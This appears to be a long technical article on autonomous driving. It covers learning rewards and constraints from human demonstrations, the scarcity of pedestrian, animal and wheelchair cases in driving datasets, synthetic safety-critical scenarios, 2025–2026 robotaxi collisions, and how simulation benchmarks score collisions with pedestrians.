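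The memory depends on the accuracy of the software that reports the events. If the software doesn't detect that the person has reached the pavement, the car waits indefinitely. If it loses track of someone and then treats them as a new person, the record that the car was yielding may be lost. A related fault affected Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

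Learning the rule itself is harder than learning one of its weights. Scobee and Sastry mention earlier work by Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and others that calculates the probability that a demonstrator was following a given rule, including rules like "do this before that". *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal-logic constraints from demonstrations and tests them in new, randomly generated environments against methods whose constraints depend only on the present state and action. All the constraint-learning methods receive the features that the true constraint uses, so the comparison tests whether a program can find the right order of events once someone has specified which events matter.

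Recorded stops leave the rule ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for vulnerable road users. At a crossing 7.2 metres wide, people who walk at 1.2 metres per second take six seconds to cross. If everyone in the recordings walks at that speed, "wait until the person has crossed" and "wait six seconds" both fit every recording. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs nine seconds, so a car following the timed rule would set off while that person still had 2.4 metres to go. Recordings of slow walkers would show which rule is right, but a dataset may have few of them.

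### When drivers do not stop

Inferring a rule from observed stops assumes that the demonstrators stop when they should. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If 999 drivers stop at the crossing and one passes two metres from the pedestrian, the program cannot learn the three-metre rule and may learn a one-metre rule instead. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work to allow for constraints that people usually obey.

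A penalty allows exceptions, but it turns a common bad habit into one the car always follows. In the earlier braking example, where stopping carries a penalty of 1 for the delay, the learned penalty for not yielding is about 2.4 if 80% of drivers yield, so the car stops. If 40% yield, it is about 0.6, which is less than the penalty for the delay. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring option would then never yield, even though 40% of the drivers it learned from did.

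Liu and colleagues tested how bad demonstrations affect a simulated running robot that was supposed to stay out of part of its track. In their datasets, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke this constraint. The trained robots broke the constraint more often as the share of bad demonstrations rose. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%.

### The Delft thesis on mixed drivers

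*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, examines programs trained on recordings of both considerate and aggressive drivers. Koev argues that these programs can master the mechanics of driving without learning which choices are considerate, such as waiting for a pedestrian. According to Koev, when the two styles are equally common, the learned reward may settle arbitrarily on one or switch between them during training. When a few dangerous drivers are mixed in with many safe ones, the reward may come to favour some of the dangerous behaviour and cause more collisions.

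Koev starts with IQ-Learn, a method that learns the long-term value of each action and calculates the reward r from those values. Training then includes an extra term that pulls r towards a target chosen by the designer:

extra term = average of (r − λR)², with R = cos(α)·r_own + sin(α)·r_social

The reward r_own covers the car's own progress and collisions. The reward r_social is positive when the car slows down for nearby traffic and negative when it forces others to brake. The angle α sets the balance between them. At 0° only r_own counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only r_social counts. The number λ scales the target. All the recordings still contribute to the original training objective, so the car can learn basic driving skills from aggressive drivers too.

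The demonstrations came in equal parts from simulated drivers trained at these three angles. In a five-by-five grid with one other vehicle, the selfish car drove through the junction without waiting, the balanced one waited for one step and the altruistic one for four. In a seven-by-seven grid with more traffic, the balanced car stopped when another vehicle was one square from the junction and sometimes crossed when it was further away. The altruistic car never crossed. In both grids, the car trained without the extra term behaved the same way as the altruistic one, so where the term changed the car's behaviour, it made the car less cautious.

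The third test used a neural network and a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights. The last column gives collisions as a share of runs that ended in a collision or an arrival.

| Training | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Collisions among completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 18% | 24% | 58% | 43% |
| Selfish target | 29% | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| Balanced target | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
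| Altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% | 92% |

Koev presents this as a trade-off between consideration and driving skill, and recommends the balanced setting. Its collision rate was six percentage points lower than the selfish setting's, and its arrival rate was nine points lower. But the two settings hardly differ in the last column, so most of the improvement came from attempting fewer crossings rather than making each one safer. The simulated experts were also poor drivers, colliding in 25% to 29% of runs.

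The extra term changed the car's driving style, which is useful if a designer wants to choose that style openly. Koev planned to test the second problem, a few dangerous drivers among many safe ones, but ran out of time.

r_social does not account for pedestrians, cyclists or wheelchair users. Koev calls this a substantial blind spot and notes that a car that stays still as a courtesy may be in the way of someone waiting to cross. One proposed remedy is a separate term for vulnerable road users, with a weight that regulators can inspect. Another is to derive the weight from how often drivers yield in real recordings. The second remedy would give pedestrians a low weight where few drivers yield, which would reproduce the original problem.

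### Whether the law or common practice should set the rule

When drivers routinely break the law at crossings, a designer has to decide whether the car should follow the law or copy the drivers. The case for the law is that a pedestrian's protection should not depend on how many drivers ignored other pedestrians. Like other hand-written rules, a legal rule needs no recordings, and an inspector can check whether the car obeys it. Koev adds that a delivery company gains from a more selfish setting while the added risk falls on everyone else on the road, so leaving the choice to the operator invites abuse.

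Supporters of common practice can reply that the law leaves out most of what makes a stop effective. It may require a driver to give way without specifying how early to slow down or how far back to stop, and pedestrians use these cues to decide whether to step out. Liu and colleagues note that drivers set their own limits on speed and distance according to traffic, weather and social norms as well as the rules of the road. Yielding habits also differ between countries, as Koev points out, so one fixed setting will not suit every street. Drivers may also exploit a car that yields much more than those around it, once they have learned that it always gives way.

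These replies are convincing about how a car should stop, but much less so about whether it should. A designer can make the legal duty to yield a constraint and use recordings to teach the car to slow down smoothly and visibly. Recordings of drivers who fail to yield would then affect the car's driving style but could not remove its duty to yield.

However, drivers sometimes do more than the law requires. Many brake for a dog that has no right of way, or for a person crossing where they shouldn't. A car that stopped only when the law gave someone priority would not give them that protection, so the designer would also need the general ban on hitting anyone, wherever they cross.

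## Whether more driving data closes the gaps

If a company wants its cars to brake for dogs and jaywalkers because human drivers do, it needs recordings of drivers doing so. Supporters of learning from data expect larger datasets to include these recordings, but that depends on how often such encounters happen and whether the labels make them possible to find.

### What the main datasets contain

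nuScenes is a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe 1,000 carefully selected scenes with expert drivers at the wheel. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, so the whole set amounts to about 5.5 hours. Annotators drew a box around each object twice a second. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* gives the number of boxes for each label, and *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists which labels count in its object-detection benchmark.

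| Label | Boxes | Share of all boxes | Class in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.30% | car |
| Adult | 208,240 | 17.86% | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.09% | left out |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% | left out |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% | left out |

An animal that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 787 animal boxes may come from as few as 20 animals, and the 503 wheelchair boxes from as few as 13 people. The routes were chosen partly to capture rare kinds of object, so an ordinary 5.5 hours of driving in the same cities would probably contain fewer of both.

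For a learned reward, the last column matters more than the counts. A detector trained on the benchmark's classes learns to label children as pedestrians but doesn't learn to label animals or wheelchairs. A reward that relies on this detector can't have a feature for animals, no matter how many cross the road in the recordings.

nuPlan is much larger. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with labels produced by software. The documentation of Tactics2D, an open-source driving simulator, lists nuPlan's categories. "Pedestrian" covers everyone on foot as well as strollers and wheelchairs. Animals belong to "generic_object", together with debris and permanent poles, so the label cannot show whether a driver braked for a dog or a cardboard box.

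nuPlan also sorts its driving into 75 types of scenario. One tag marks a car that is waiting for a pedestrian to cross, while another marks only that a pedestrian is on a crosswalk nearby. The first is far more useful for learning a reward.

Xu and colleagues built Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset entirely from situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Its categories do not show how many of the 4,021 short segments involve an animal. Another Waymo dataset labels ground animals and birds in a subset of 100,000 camera images. Perception software can learn from these images what a dog looks like, but the labels do not record whether the driver braked for it.

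### Being present and making the driver react

Most pedestrians in a recording have no effect on the weight a reward gives to hitting pedestrians. Maximum entropy IRL changes a weight only when the driver's choice differs from the average candidate on that feature. If someone is walking along the pavement and all 30 candidates stay in the lane, the collision feature is zero for the driver and every candidate, so the weight does not change, however many such scenes are recorded. If the person steps into the road and 20 of the 30 candidates would hit them but the driver does not, the weight changes. The difference is 0 − 20/30, or about −0.67, when the candidates are equally probable.

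A feature for the distance to the nearest pedestrian contributes something only if the candidate trajectories pass the person at different distances, meaning the driver could have left more or less room.

Two groups of researchers have searched public datasets for pedestrians who crossed. Yau, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2020), in *Graph-SIM*, searched the 850 publicly labelled nuScenes scenes for people who appeared in front of the car and close to the road. They selected 719, of whom 149 crossed. *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles* (2021) kept only people who, among other conditions, came within 50 metres and appeared first on one side of the car and then on the other. That left 200 cases in nuScenes, 117 in Waymo's data, and 20 in 350 scenes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. None of the Lyft cases involved jaywalking.

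Even these are counts of crossings, not of drivers who gave way. Some of the 149 people may have crossed while the car was waiting at a red light, and such a stop is little evidence of how the driver values pedestrians.

Another result from Yau and colleagues suggests that the car's motion and the pedestrian's decision are closely linked. Their program predicted who would cross from half a second of observations, taken one to two seconds beforehand. Its F1 score was 0.349 with the pedestrian's own motion as an extra input and 0.730 with the car's motion instead. They attribute the difference to pedestrians being more willing to cross in front of a slow car. But the driver may also have slowed because the pedestrian was about to cross, or both may have been obeying a traffic light. The scene demonstrates yielding only if the driver slowed for the pedestrian.

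### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain some. Training a neural network involves averaging the changes that many individual scenes would make to it. Ordinary scenes add noise to this average but almost nothing useful to safety, and there are so many of them that the noise can hide the contribution of the few dangerous scenes.

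They prove a simple result about the size of this effect. Let ρ be the share of scenes that are safety-critical. If the changes from ordinary scenes cancel out on average but are individually as large as those from critical scenes, then

σ²(all scenes) ≥ σ²(critical scenes only) / ρ

where σ² is the variance of the estimated change. If one scene in a million is critical, including the ordinary scenes makes the variance at least a million times larger.

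In a simplified example, one scene in 10,000 is critical and, on average, changes the network by 1 in the right direction. Every scene also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over n scenes, the useful change is 1/10,000 and the noise is 1/√n. For the useful change to be twice the noise, n has to be 400 million. If the program could pick out the critical scenes and train only on those, it would need just four, which it would find in about 40,000 scenes.

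The main difficulty is picking out the moments that contain information about safety. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because a program also needs near misses to learn which actions prevent a crash. Even within a crash recording, the seconds before anything goes wrong may contain no such information.

A reward that is a weighted sum avoids some of this noise. Scenes without an animal add zero to the change in the animal weight, so they don't obscure the effect of scenes that have one. A neural network reward has no separate animal weight, and every scene changes the parameters it uses to score animals. Either kind of reward can learn about animals from the recordings only if at least one scene contains an animal.

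### How far someone has to drive

Suppose a lone animal forces a driver to stop once in every 100,000 kilometres, and that these encounters happen independently. The probability that d kilometres of recordings contain no such case is

P(none) = e^(−d/100,000)

For 10,000 kilometres, the chance of recording no cases is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the recordings need to cover about 300,000 kilometres. One case may not be enough, because in the earlier braking example the learned penalty exceeded the penalty for the delay only after three encounters. A 95% chance of at least three cases requires about 630,000 kilometres.

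At an average of 20 kilometres per hour, nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving cover about 26,000 kilometres. If a case occurs on average once every 100,000 kilometres, there is a 77% chance that nuPlan contains none. For the 556 hours of driving used for DriveIRL, the chance is 89%. A company whose fleet covers a million kilometres would record ten cases on average, and the chance that it records none is about 1 in 22,000.

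So a large fleet can solve the problem for animals as a group, but each extra condition makes the case rarer. If one in 20 of these stops is for a deer at night, such a stop happens once in two million kilometres, and a fleet must drive six million kilometres to have a 95% chance of recording one.

Real encounters also cluster in place and time. Deer cross particular roads, mostly at certain times of day and year, so a fleet that works in a city centre could drive many times this distance without meeting one. More recordings from the same streets mostly repeat what the data already contains. Mahmud and colleagues saw this on a small scale when adding more ranked trajectories from the same source stopped improving the accuracy of their rewards.

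### Giving rare moments more weight

An easier remedy is to make more use of the rare cases already in the data. Li and Okhrin did this when they used reinforcement learning to train a car to limit the risk to other road users. The risk score was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, and ordinary training rarely revisited the spikes.

Their program stores past moments and replays some more often than others, depending on how badly it predicted the reward and risk that followed. It adjusts the balance between these two errors during training. The table shows the average risk to others in the 75 test scenes for cars trained to account for everyone's risk.

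| Limit on total risk score | With prioritised replay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |

Prioritised replay lowered the risk at every limit, although the variation between scenes was about as large as the averages. It was less reliable for cars trained to consider only their own risk. At the middle limit, it raised the risk those cars posed to others from 0.128 to 0.157.

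Unlike the weighting in RedLight-VLA, prioritised replay does not change the training objective, because Li and Okhrin correct for the extra replays. By the end of training, a moment replayed ten times as often as average counts a tenth as much each time. The model therefore learns rare moments sooner, but their total weight stays the same.

These cars learned from a hand-written reward, so the results show only that the method helps a car learn to act on a reward. Both kinds of weighting also apply only to examples already in the data, so they can't help with lone dogs if the data contain none.

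### Generating dangerous encounters

Simulation can supply cases that nobody has recorded. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian on 336 real encounters, filmed by drone, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian were less than five seconds from colliding. The two then practised in the CARLA simulator, where the learned behaviour replaced CARLA's own whenever the time to collision fell below five seconds.

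The result was 198,157 encounters, or about 590 for each real one. Pu and colleagues report that the movements were statistically equivalent to the real ones and that people could not tell the two apart. Conflicts became more common at higher speeds, and pedestrians gave way more often to vehicles that were close or fast, as they do on real streets.

This improves on simulators in which everyone follows fixed rules. But the encounters come from eight set-ups, with four crossing directions at each of two places, so the number of episodes is a poor measure of their variety. They would include a wheelchair user or a dog only if someone had added one.

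The simulated drivers were also trained by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward. A program that learned a reward from these episodes would partly recover the simulated drivers' own reward, including whatever weight it gave to pedestrians.

### Adding pedestrians where a model fails

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, generate new cases based on what a driving model does badly. They reconstructed 140 nuScenes scenes in 3D so that software could render them from new camera positions. In each scene, they placed a parked vehicle near the kerb and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it. Each encounter has a control copy with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

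The dataset has 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions of a model, and 20 for the final test. The test contains 200 encounters, 160 with adults and 40 with children. The pedestrian comes into view between 1.1 and 2 seconds before a car travelling at 4 metres per second would reach the crossing point.

After each round of training, the program measures how often the model's plans hit the pedestrian in each of four ranges of warning time. It then divides the next 400 training encounters among the ranges in proportion to their failure rates. If the rates were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, for example, the four ranges would get 160, 120, 80 and 40 encounters. Ordinary nuScenes recordings make up 80% of the training mix so that the model keeps its existing skills.

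Luo and colleagues applied this to three models that plan from camera images. The table shows the results on the final test, before training and after five rounds.

| Model | Plans without a collision | Slows before the parked vehicle | Brakes more once the pedestrian appears | Brakes needlessly in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 26.1% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoVLA, after | 57.9% | 57.5% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
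| ReCogDrive, before | 39.0% | 29.7% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| ReCogDrive, after | 76.5% | 63.1% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| LAW, before | 96.7% | 100.0% | 3.5% | 100.0% |
| LAW, after | 79.1% | 87.2% | 55.0% | 0.6% |

At first, LAW avoided collisions by hardly moving. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down before the parked vehicle, but still seldom braked harder when the pedestrian appeared.

When Luo and colleagues left the controls out of ReCogDrive's training, its share of plans without a collision rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress score on the roads without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224. Without the controls, nearly every added vehicle in the training data had a pedestrian behind it, so the model learned to brake for the vehicle. This is the same kind of spurious correlation as the person and the dogs, but here the designers could remove it by deleting the pedestrian.

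Choosing cases by failure rate also helped. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% when the program updated the failure rates after each round, and about 69% when it spread the new encounters evenly or at random.

Better plans did not always mean fewer collisions. When AutoVLA controlled the simulated car, the share of encounters in which it hit the pedestrian rose from 35.6% before training to 74.9% afterwards. Two further rounds of training, with the model driving in the simulator, reduced this to 12.3%. ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 43.6% to 9.8% after the initial training, and to 4.9% after the further rounds.

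Luo and colleagues then let ReCogDrive control the speed of a full-sized car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model got past safely in one of five runs, and the model with five rounds of training in four of five. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the trained model would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The trained model was driving at 2.87 metres per second when the dummy appeared, compared with 3.98 for the original, which left it 3.6 seconds to respond instead of 1.9. Neither model brought the car to a full stop. The version with the extra practice, which had the fewest collisions of the three in simulation, got past safely in only two runs.

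### Who decides what the synthetic driver does

In the added encounters, the models copied the driving of a hand-written program, which Luo and colleagues call the expert, rather than a human. The program slows the car to 4 metres per second before it reaches the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone is behind that vehicle. When a pedestrian appears, the program waits half a second to imitate a reaction time, then brakes to stop a metre short. It sets off again half a second after the pedestrian has moved 1.5 metres beyond the middle of the car's path.

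The choice of 4 metres per second has a large effect on safety. With 1.1 seconds of warning, the car is 4.4 metres from the crossing point when the pedestrian appears. It covers 2 metres during the reaction time and stops a metre short, which leaves 1.4 metres for braking and requires a deceleration of

4² / (2 × 1.4) ≈ 5.7 metres per second squared

At 6 metres per second, the car would cover 3 metres before braking. It would then have to decelerate at about 13 metres per second squared to stop at the crossing point, which is more than ordinary brakes can manage.

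Slowing down also adds delay, since driving 20 metres at 4 metres per second instead of 10 takes three seconds longer. Engineers hoped to learn judgements like how much delay to accept in case a child is behind a parked van from human drivers, but here they made this one themselves by choosing 4 metres per second. A reward learned from these demonstrations would put less weight on pedestrians if the engineers had chosen 6.

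They also chose who steps out, and made one in five of the pedestrians in the test a child, whereas nuScenes has about one box around a child for every 100 around adults. Synthetic data has the advantage that engineers can make a rare group as common as they like. But the program uses the failure rates only to choose between different warning times in an encounter that someone has already thought of, so the rates cannot reveal that the model also ignores dogs.

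An engineer who thinks of this case can add a lone dog to the scene, but must then tell the expert whether to stop. If the expert stops, the new data rule out the person-only reward, but only because the engineer decided that it should stop. The engineer also makes the decision when the expert drives over a plastic bag.

Synthetic data are still useful because training on rendered images teaches a car to follow the expert's rule from what its cameras show. The expert can use the exact position of everyone in the simulated scene, while a real car has only its sensors. However, the data no longer provide independent evidence of how human drivers treat pedestrians.

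Luo and colleagues note that a person could act as the expert instead, for instance by driving remotely. This would bring human judgement back into the added scenes, although people who know that nobody can get hurt may drive less carefully than on a street.

### Robotaxi collisions in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxi companies have far more driving to learn from than any public dataset contains. By July 2025, Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles (160 million kilometres) without a human driver. If a lone animal forces a stop once every 100,000 kilometres, that distance would include about 1,600 such stops.

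Waymo's cars have nevertheless hit animals and at least one child. On 27 October 2025, one of them killed a cat named KitKat in San Francisco. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. About a month later, another Waymo car hit an unleashed dog in the same city.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which opened an investigation, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries.

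No public evidence ties any of these three collisions to a learned reward. The cat may have been where the car's sensors could not detect it, in which case perception failed. The Santa Monica collision is closer to the encounters that Luo and colleagues built, and the car's 17 mph is nearly twice the speed at which their expert passes a parked vehicle. NHTSA is asking, among other things, whether the car was cautious enough for a street with a school and young children nearby. More recordings from that street would show how fast human drivers pass the school, but not whether they pass it slowly enough.

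## What simulated tests show about pedestrians

Developers first use simulation to test how a car responds to a child, because they can't wait for collisions like the one in Santa Monica to find out. A benchmark is a fixed set of simulated drives with rules for scoring them. Developers compete on the scores, so the scoring rules influence how much work they put into protecting pedestrians.

### What a hit costs on the CARLA leaderboard

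The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard that tests cars on set routes through a series of staged situations. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* includes a pedestrian who comes out from behind a parked vehicle, and a pedestrian or bicycle in the road while the car is manoeuvring. ScenarioRunner, the software that stages such scenes, also has a group using a crosswalk and a pedestrian who crosses as the car turns. ScenarioRunner's *List of Supported Scenarios* includes a cyclist who suddenly rides into the car's path and later clears the road. The cyclist follows a script and does not judge whether the car will stop.

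CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula:

driving score = R / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign, with no separate coefficient for hitting an animal.

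A car that completes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 100/(1 + 1) = 50. A car that safely and permanently stops after 45% of the route scores 45, or less if it gets a penalty for a timeout or for driving too slowly. A car therefore scores higher if it hits one pedestrian and finishes than if it stops permanently in the first half of the route.

Under the rules, a car that stops for a pedestrian, waits until the road is clear and then finishes without an infraction still scores 100. The comparison matters for cars that stop correctly but fail to set off again, as in the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found.

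CARLA introduced this formula in March 2025 because entrants had learned to raise their scores by ending a drive early. The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* uses the older kind of rule, which multiplies the score by 0.5 for every pedestrian hit. The table compares the two rules for a car that hits one pedestrian in each quarter of the route.

| Route completed | Pedestrians hit | Score under the older rule | Score under the current rule |
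|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 3 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 6.3 | 20.0 |

Driving past the halfway point added nothing to this car's score under the older rule, but under the current rule the score keeps rising as the car hits more people.

The same problem appears in real results. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars on a simulated road and moved them together until they left too little room to pass. SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision and language, pushed through in all 12 runs on the blocked road and scored 52.2 on average. The three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Pushing through did not always lead to a higher score, since another model that never stopped averaged 36.1.

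Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages how often the car gets through a passable road without contact and how often it stops at a blocked one. A car that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that never stops but gets through every passable road without contact. SimLingo scored 0.28, the best learned model 0.60, and a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data 0.74. These scores also include left turns across oncoming traffic, where the right decision may be to wait.

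### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive, which also uses CARLA, has 220 short routes covering 44 types of situation, with one situation per route. It measures a driving score and a success rate, the share of routes completed without a serious infraction. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 97.7 on each of two versions of the benchmark, with success rates of 92.7% and 93.2%. Its system adds programmed driving skills and a safety filter to an existing driving model.

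Both scores are averages over all 44 types, so they can be high even if a car fails with pedestrians. If four of the types involve a pedestrian, that would be about 20 routes. If a car hit the pedestrian on all of them, halving its score each time, and drove perfectly on the other 200, it would average 95.5, more than the 89.7 that ROSE-Drive's driving model scored by itself on the older version.

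A breakdown of failures is more useful. *TrajWAM* (2026) analyses 220 routes, of which the model completed 166 successfully. On another 24 it reached its destination but committed an infraction: nine route deviations, eight collisions with vehicles, five departures from the lane, one red light and one collision with a fixed object. None involved a pedestrian. This is encouraging, but zero hits in 20 pedestrian routes would still be compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 14%. The breakdown also excludes the 30 routes that the model failed to finish.

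Small differences in score between systems may not mean much. Bulat and colleagues ran the same model on the same CARLA scene with identical settings and got 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others, because the simulation diverges after a collision.

### Animals and people in unexpected places

A car may do well on Bench2Drive because it has learned what CARLA's own pedestrians look like and where they appear. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this with 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new. In the animal scenes, for example, one of 17 kinds of animal crosses the road in place of a pedestrian.

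The changes fall into four categories, two of which matter most here. In one, the car has to slow or stop for something unfamiliar, such as an animal, a stop sign partly covered by snow or a car braking without brake lights. In the other, it has to do something that was rare in its training, such as staying behind people walking along the lane. The table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate on the changed routes, and its difference from the result on the matching ordinary routes.

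| Model | Unfamiliar object or road user | Change | Unfamiliar behaviour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.6 | −6.2% | 36.7 | −59.7% |
| TransFuser++ | 77.0 | −7.8% | 47.2 | −43.9% |
| SimLingo | 71.1 | −9.0% | 31.2 | −64.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.9 | −5.6% | 42.6 | −46.6% |

The small drops in the first category suggest that the models can often transfer what they learned about stopping for pedestrians. But the category mixes animals with signs and vehicles, so these figures don't show how much worse the models did with animals. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras. They often misclassified or ignored compact ones, such as pigs and crocodiles, and may respond to a small dog in a similar way.

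SimLingo did much worse with people walking along the lane. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. Its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The matching route has nobody on the road, so the drop shows the effect of pedestrians appearing in an unfamiliar place and doesn't compare them with another kind of road user.

Adding ROSE-Drive to another driving model, BridgeDrive, raised its driving score on Fail2Drive from 86.8 to 90.3 and its success rate from 85% to 96.5%. These results combine the ordinary and changed routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) notes that Fail2Drive multiplies the score by 0.7 when a scene times out, so at least some of the benchmark's penalties are still multiplicative.

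### NAVSIM, nuPlan and log replay

NAVSIM scores planned trajectories on scenes from real recordings, and it penalizes hitting people more heavily than CARLA does. If the car is at fault in a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, its collision score is 0. That score multiplies the rest of the result, so the total is also 0, however much progress the car makes. A single collision with a static object gives a collision score of 0.5. NAVSIM takes its labels from nuPlan, which puts animals in the class "generic objects". NAVSIM counts that class as static, along with traffic cones, so a planner that drives into a dog can keep half of its score.

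NAVSIM's collision score does not separate pedestrians from other road users. nuPlan can test a planner in closed loop on recorded traffic. It tags cars that are waiting for someone to cross, so it could give separate results for pedestrian scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that nuPlan lacks a variety of rare events. A later benchmark, interPlan, adds dangerous interactions but tests only the planner, without camera images or other sensor data.

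NAVSIM is non-reactive, which means that other road users do not respond to the tested car. In log replay, a simulator makes them repeat their recorded movements, which can hide a failure to yield. Suppose a human driver slowed down 30 metres from a crosswalk, and a waiting pedestrian saw this and stepped out four seconds later. In the replay, the tested car keeps going at 10 metres per second and reaches the crosswalk after three seconds. The pedestrian steps out behind it one second later, so the simulator records no collision and full progress.

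Log replay can also penalise a car for yielding. If the human driver didn't stop, the recorded pedestrian stayed on the kerb until the car had gone. A tested car that stops to let this pedestrian cross loses progress, because the pedestrian still won't move until the time they did in the recording.

A third error makes the tested car look more dangerous than it is. If the car arrives a little earlier than the recorded one, a replayed pedestrian may walk into its side, though a real person would have stopped. Rules about fault remove some of these false collisions, but they cannot show what the person would have done.

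### Simulated pedestrians that react

Realistic tests need simulated pedestrians that move and decide like people. In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr bring human motion from video and motion capture into the CARLA simulator. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated pedestrian that chooses when to cross and can change that decision halfway.

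The pedestrian can perceive only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and its estimates of their distance contain random errors. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement starts about 0.35 seconds after the decision. It walks at 1.2 metres per second and runs at 3 metres per second.

Wang and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian by reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. The pedestrian earned 40 points for reaching the other side and lost 120 for being hit. It also lost smaller amounts for taking time, coming within 3 metres of a vehicle, running and stepping back. It practised on many crosswalks in one CARLA town, among vehicles that did not yield to pedestrians but could slow down for traffic lights or queues.

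Wang and colleagues then looked for ten behaviours known from studies of real pedestrians. In 6,000 simulated crossings, the model's pedestrians more often hesitated, turned back after stepping out, and crossed one lane at a time when traffic was dense. In separate experiments, they accepted shorter gaps after a long wait. They also started to cross earlier when a car approached slowly or stopped further from the crosswalk.

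For gaps and yielding, the model reproduced the trends measured in an earlier experiment with people, but not the exact timing. For most of the other behaviours, the only check was whether the effect went in the direction reported in earlier studies. This supports using the model to test whether a car's braking is clear enough for pedestrians to understand, but not using it to predict how often a car will hit people on a real street.

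| Outcome | Human-like model | CARLA's standard pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossings | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Hit by a vehicle | 7.5% | 23.3% |

A collision rate of 7.5% is still far above that of real pedestrians, and the reward may be partly responsible. Arriving earns 40 points and being hit loses 120. If staying on the kerb scores 0, then counting only these points, crossing has a positive expected score until the chance of being hit reaches 25%, where 40 × 0.75 = 120 × 0.25.

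With this model, a car that brakes late could make a pedestrian hesitate or retreat, which a scripted pedestrian would not do. Wang and colleagues have not yet used it to test a driving system, so its effect on benchmark scores is unknown. The model also doesn't cover jaywalking, traffic signals, groups, or differences in age and mobility. Simulating a wheelchair user who cannot run or step back quickly would require a different set of actions.

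### A benchmark score belongs to the whole system

All of these tests grade a complete driving system or planner, so they can't show whether a good result came from the reward or from another part that may have prevented a collision. The ROSE-Drive experiments show how much those other parts can contribute. They kept the learned driving model AutoMoT unchanged and varied the rest of the system on 62 Bench2Drive routes, some chosen because AutoMoT did badly on them.

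| System | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 83.7 | 39 |
| AutoMoT with extra perception and a safety filter | 87.0 | 41 |
| Full ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | 99.8 | 60 |
| ROSE-Drive with a rule-based planner instead of AutoMoT | 71.8 | 27 |

The success rate rises from 63% to 97% across the first three rows, even though the learned model is the same in all three. The last row shows that the learned model still contributes a lot. But you can't tell from the 99.8 alone how AutoMoT itself treats pedestrians.

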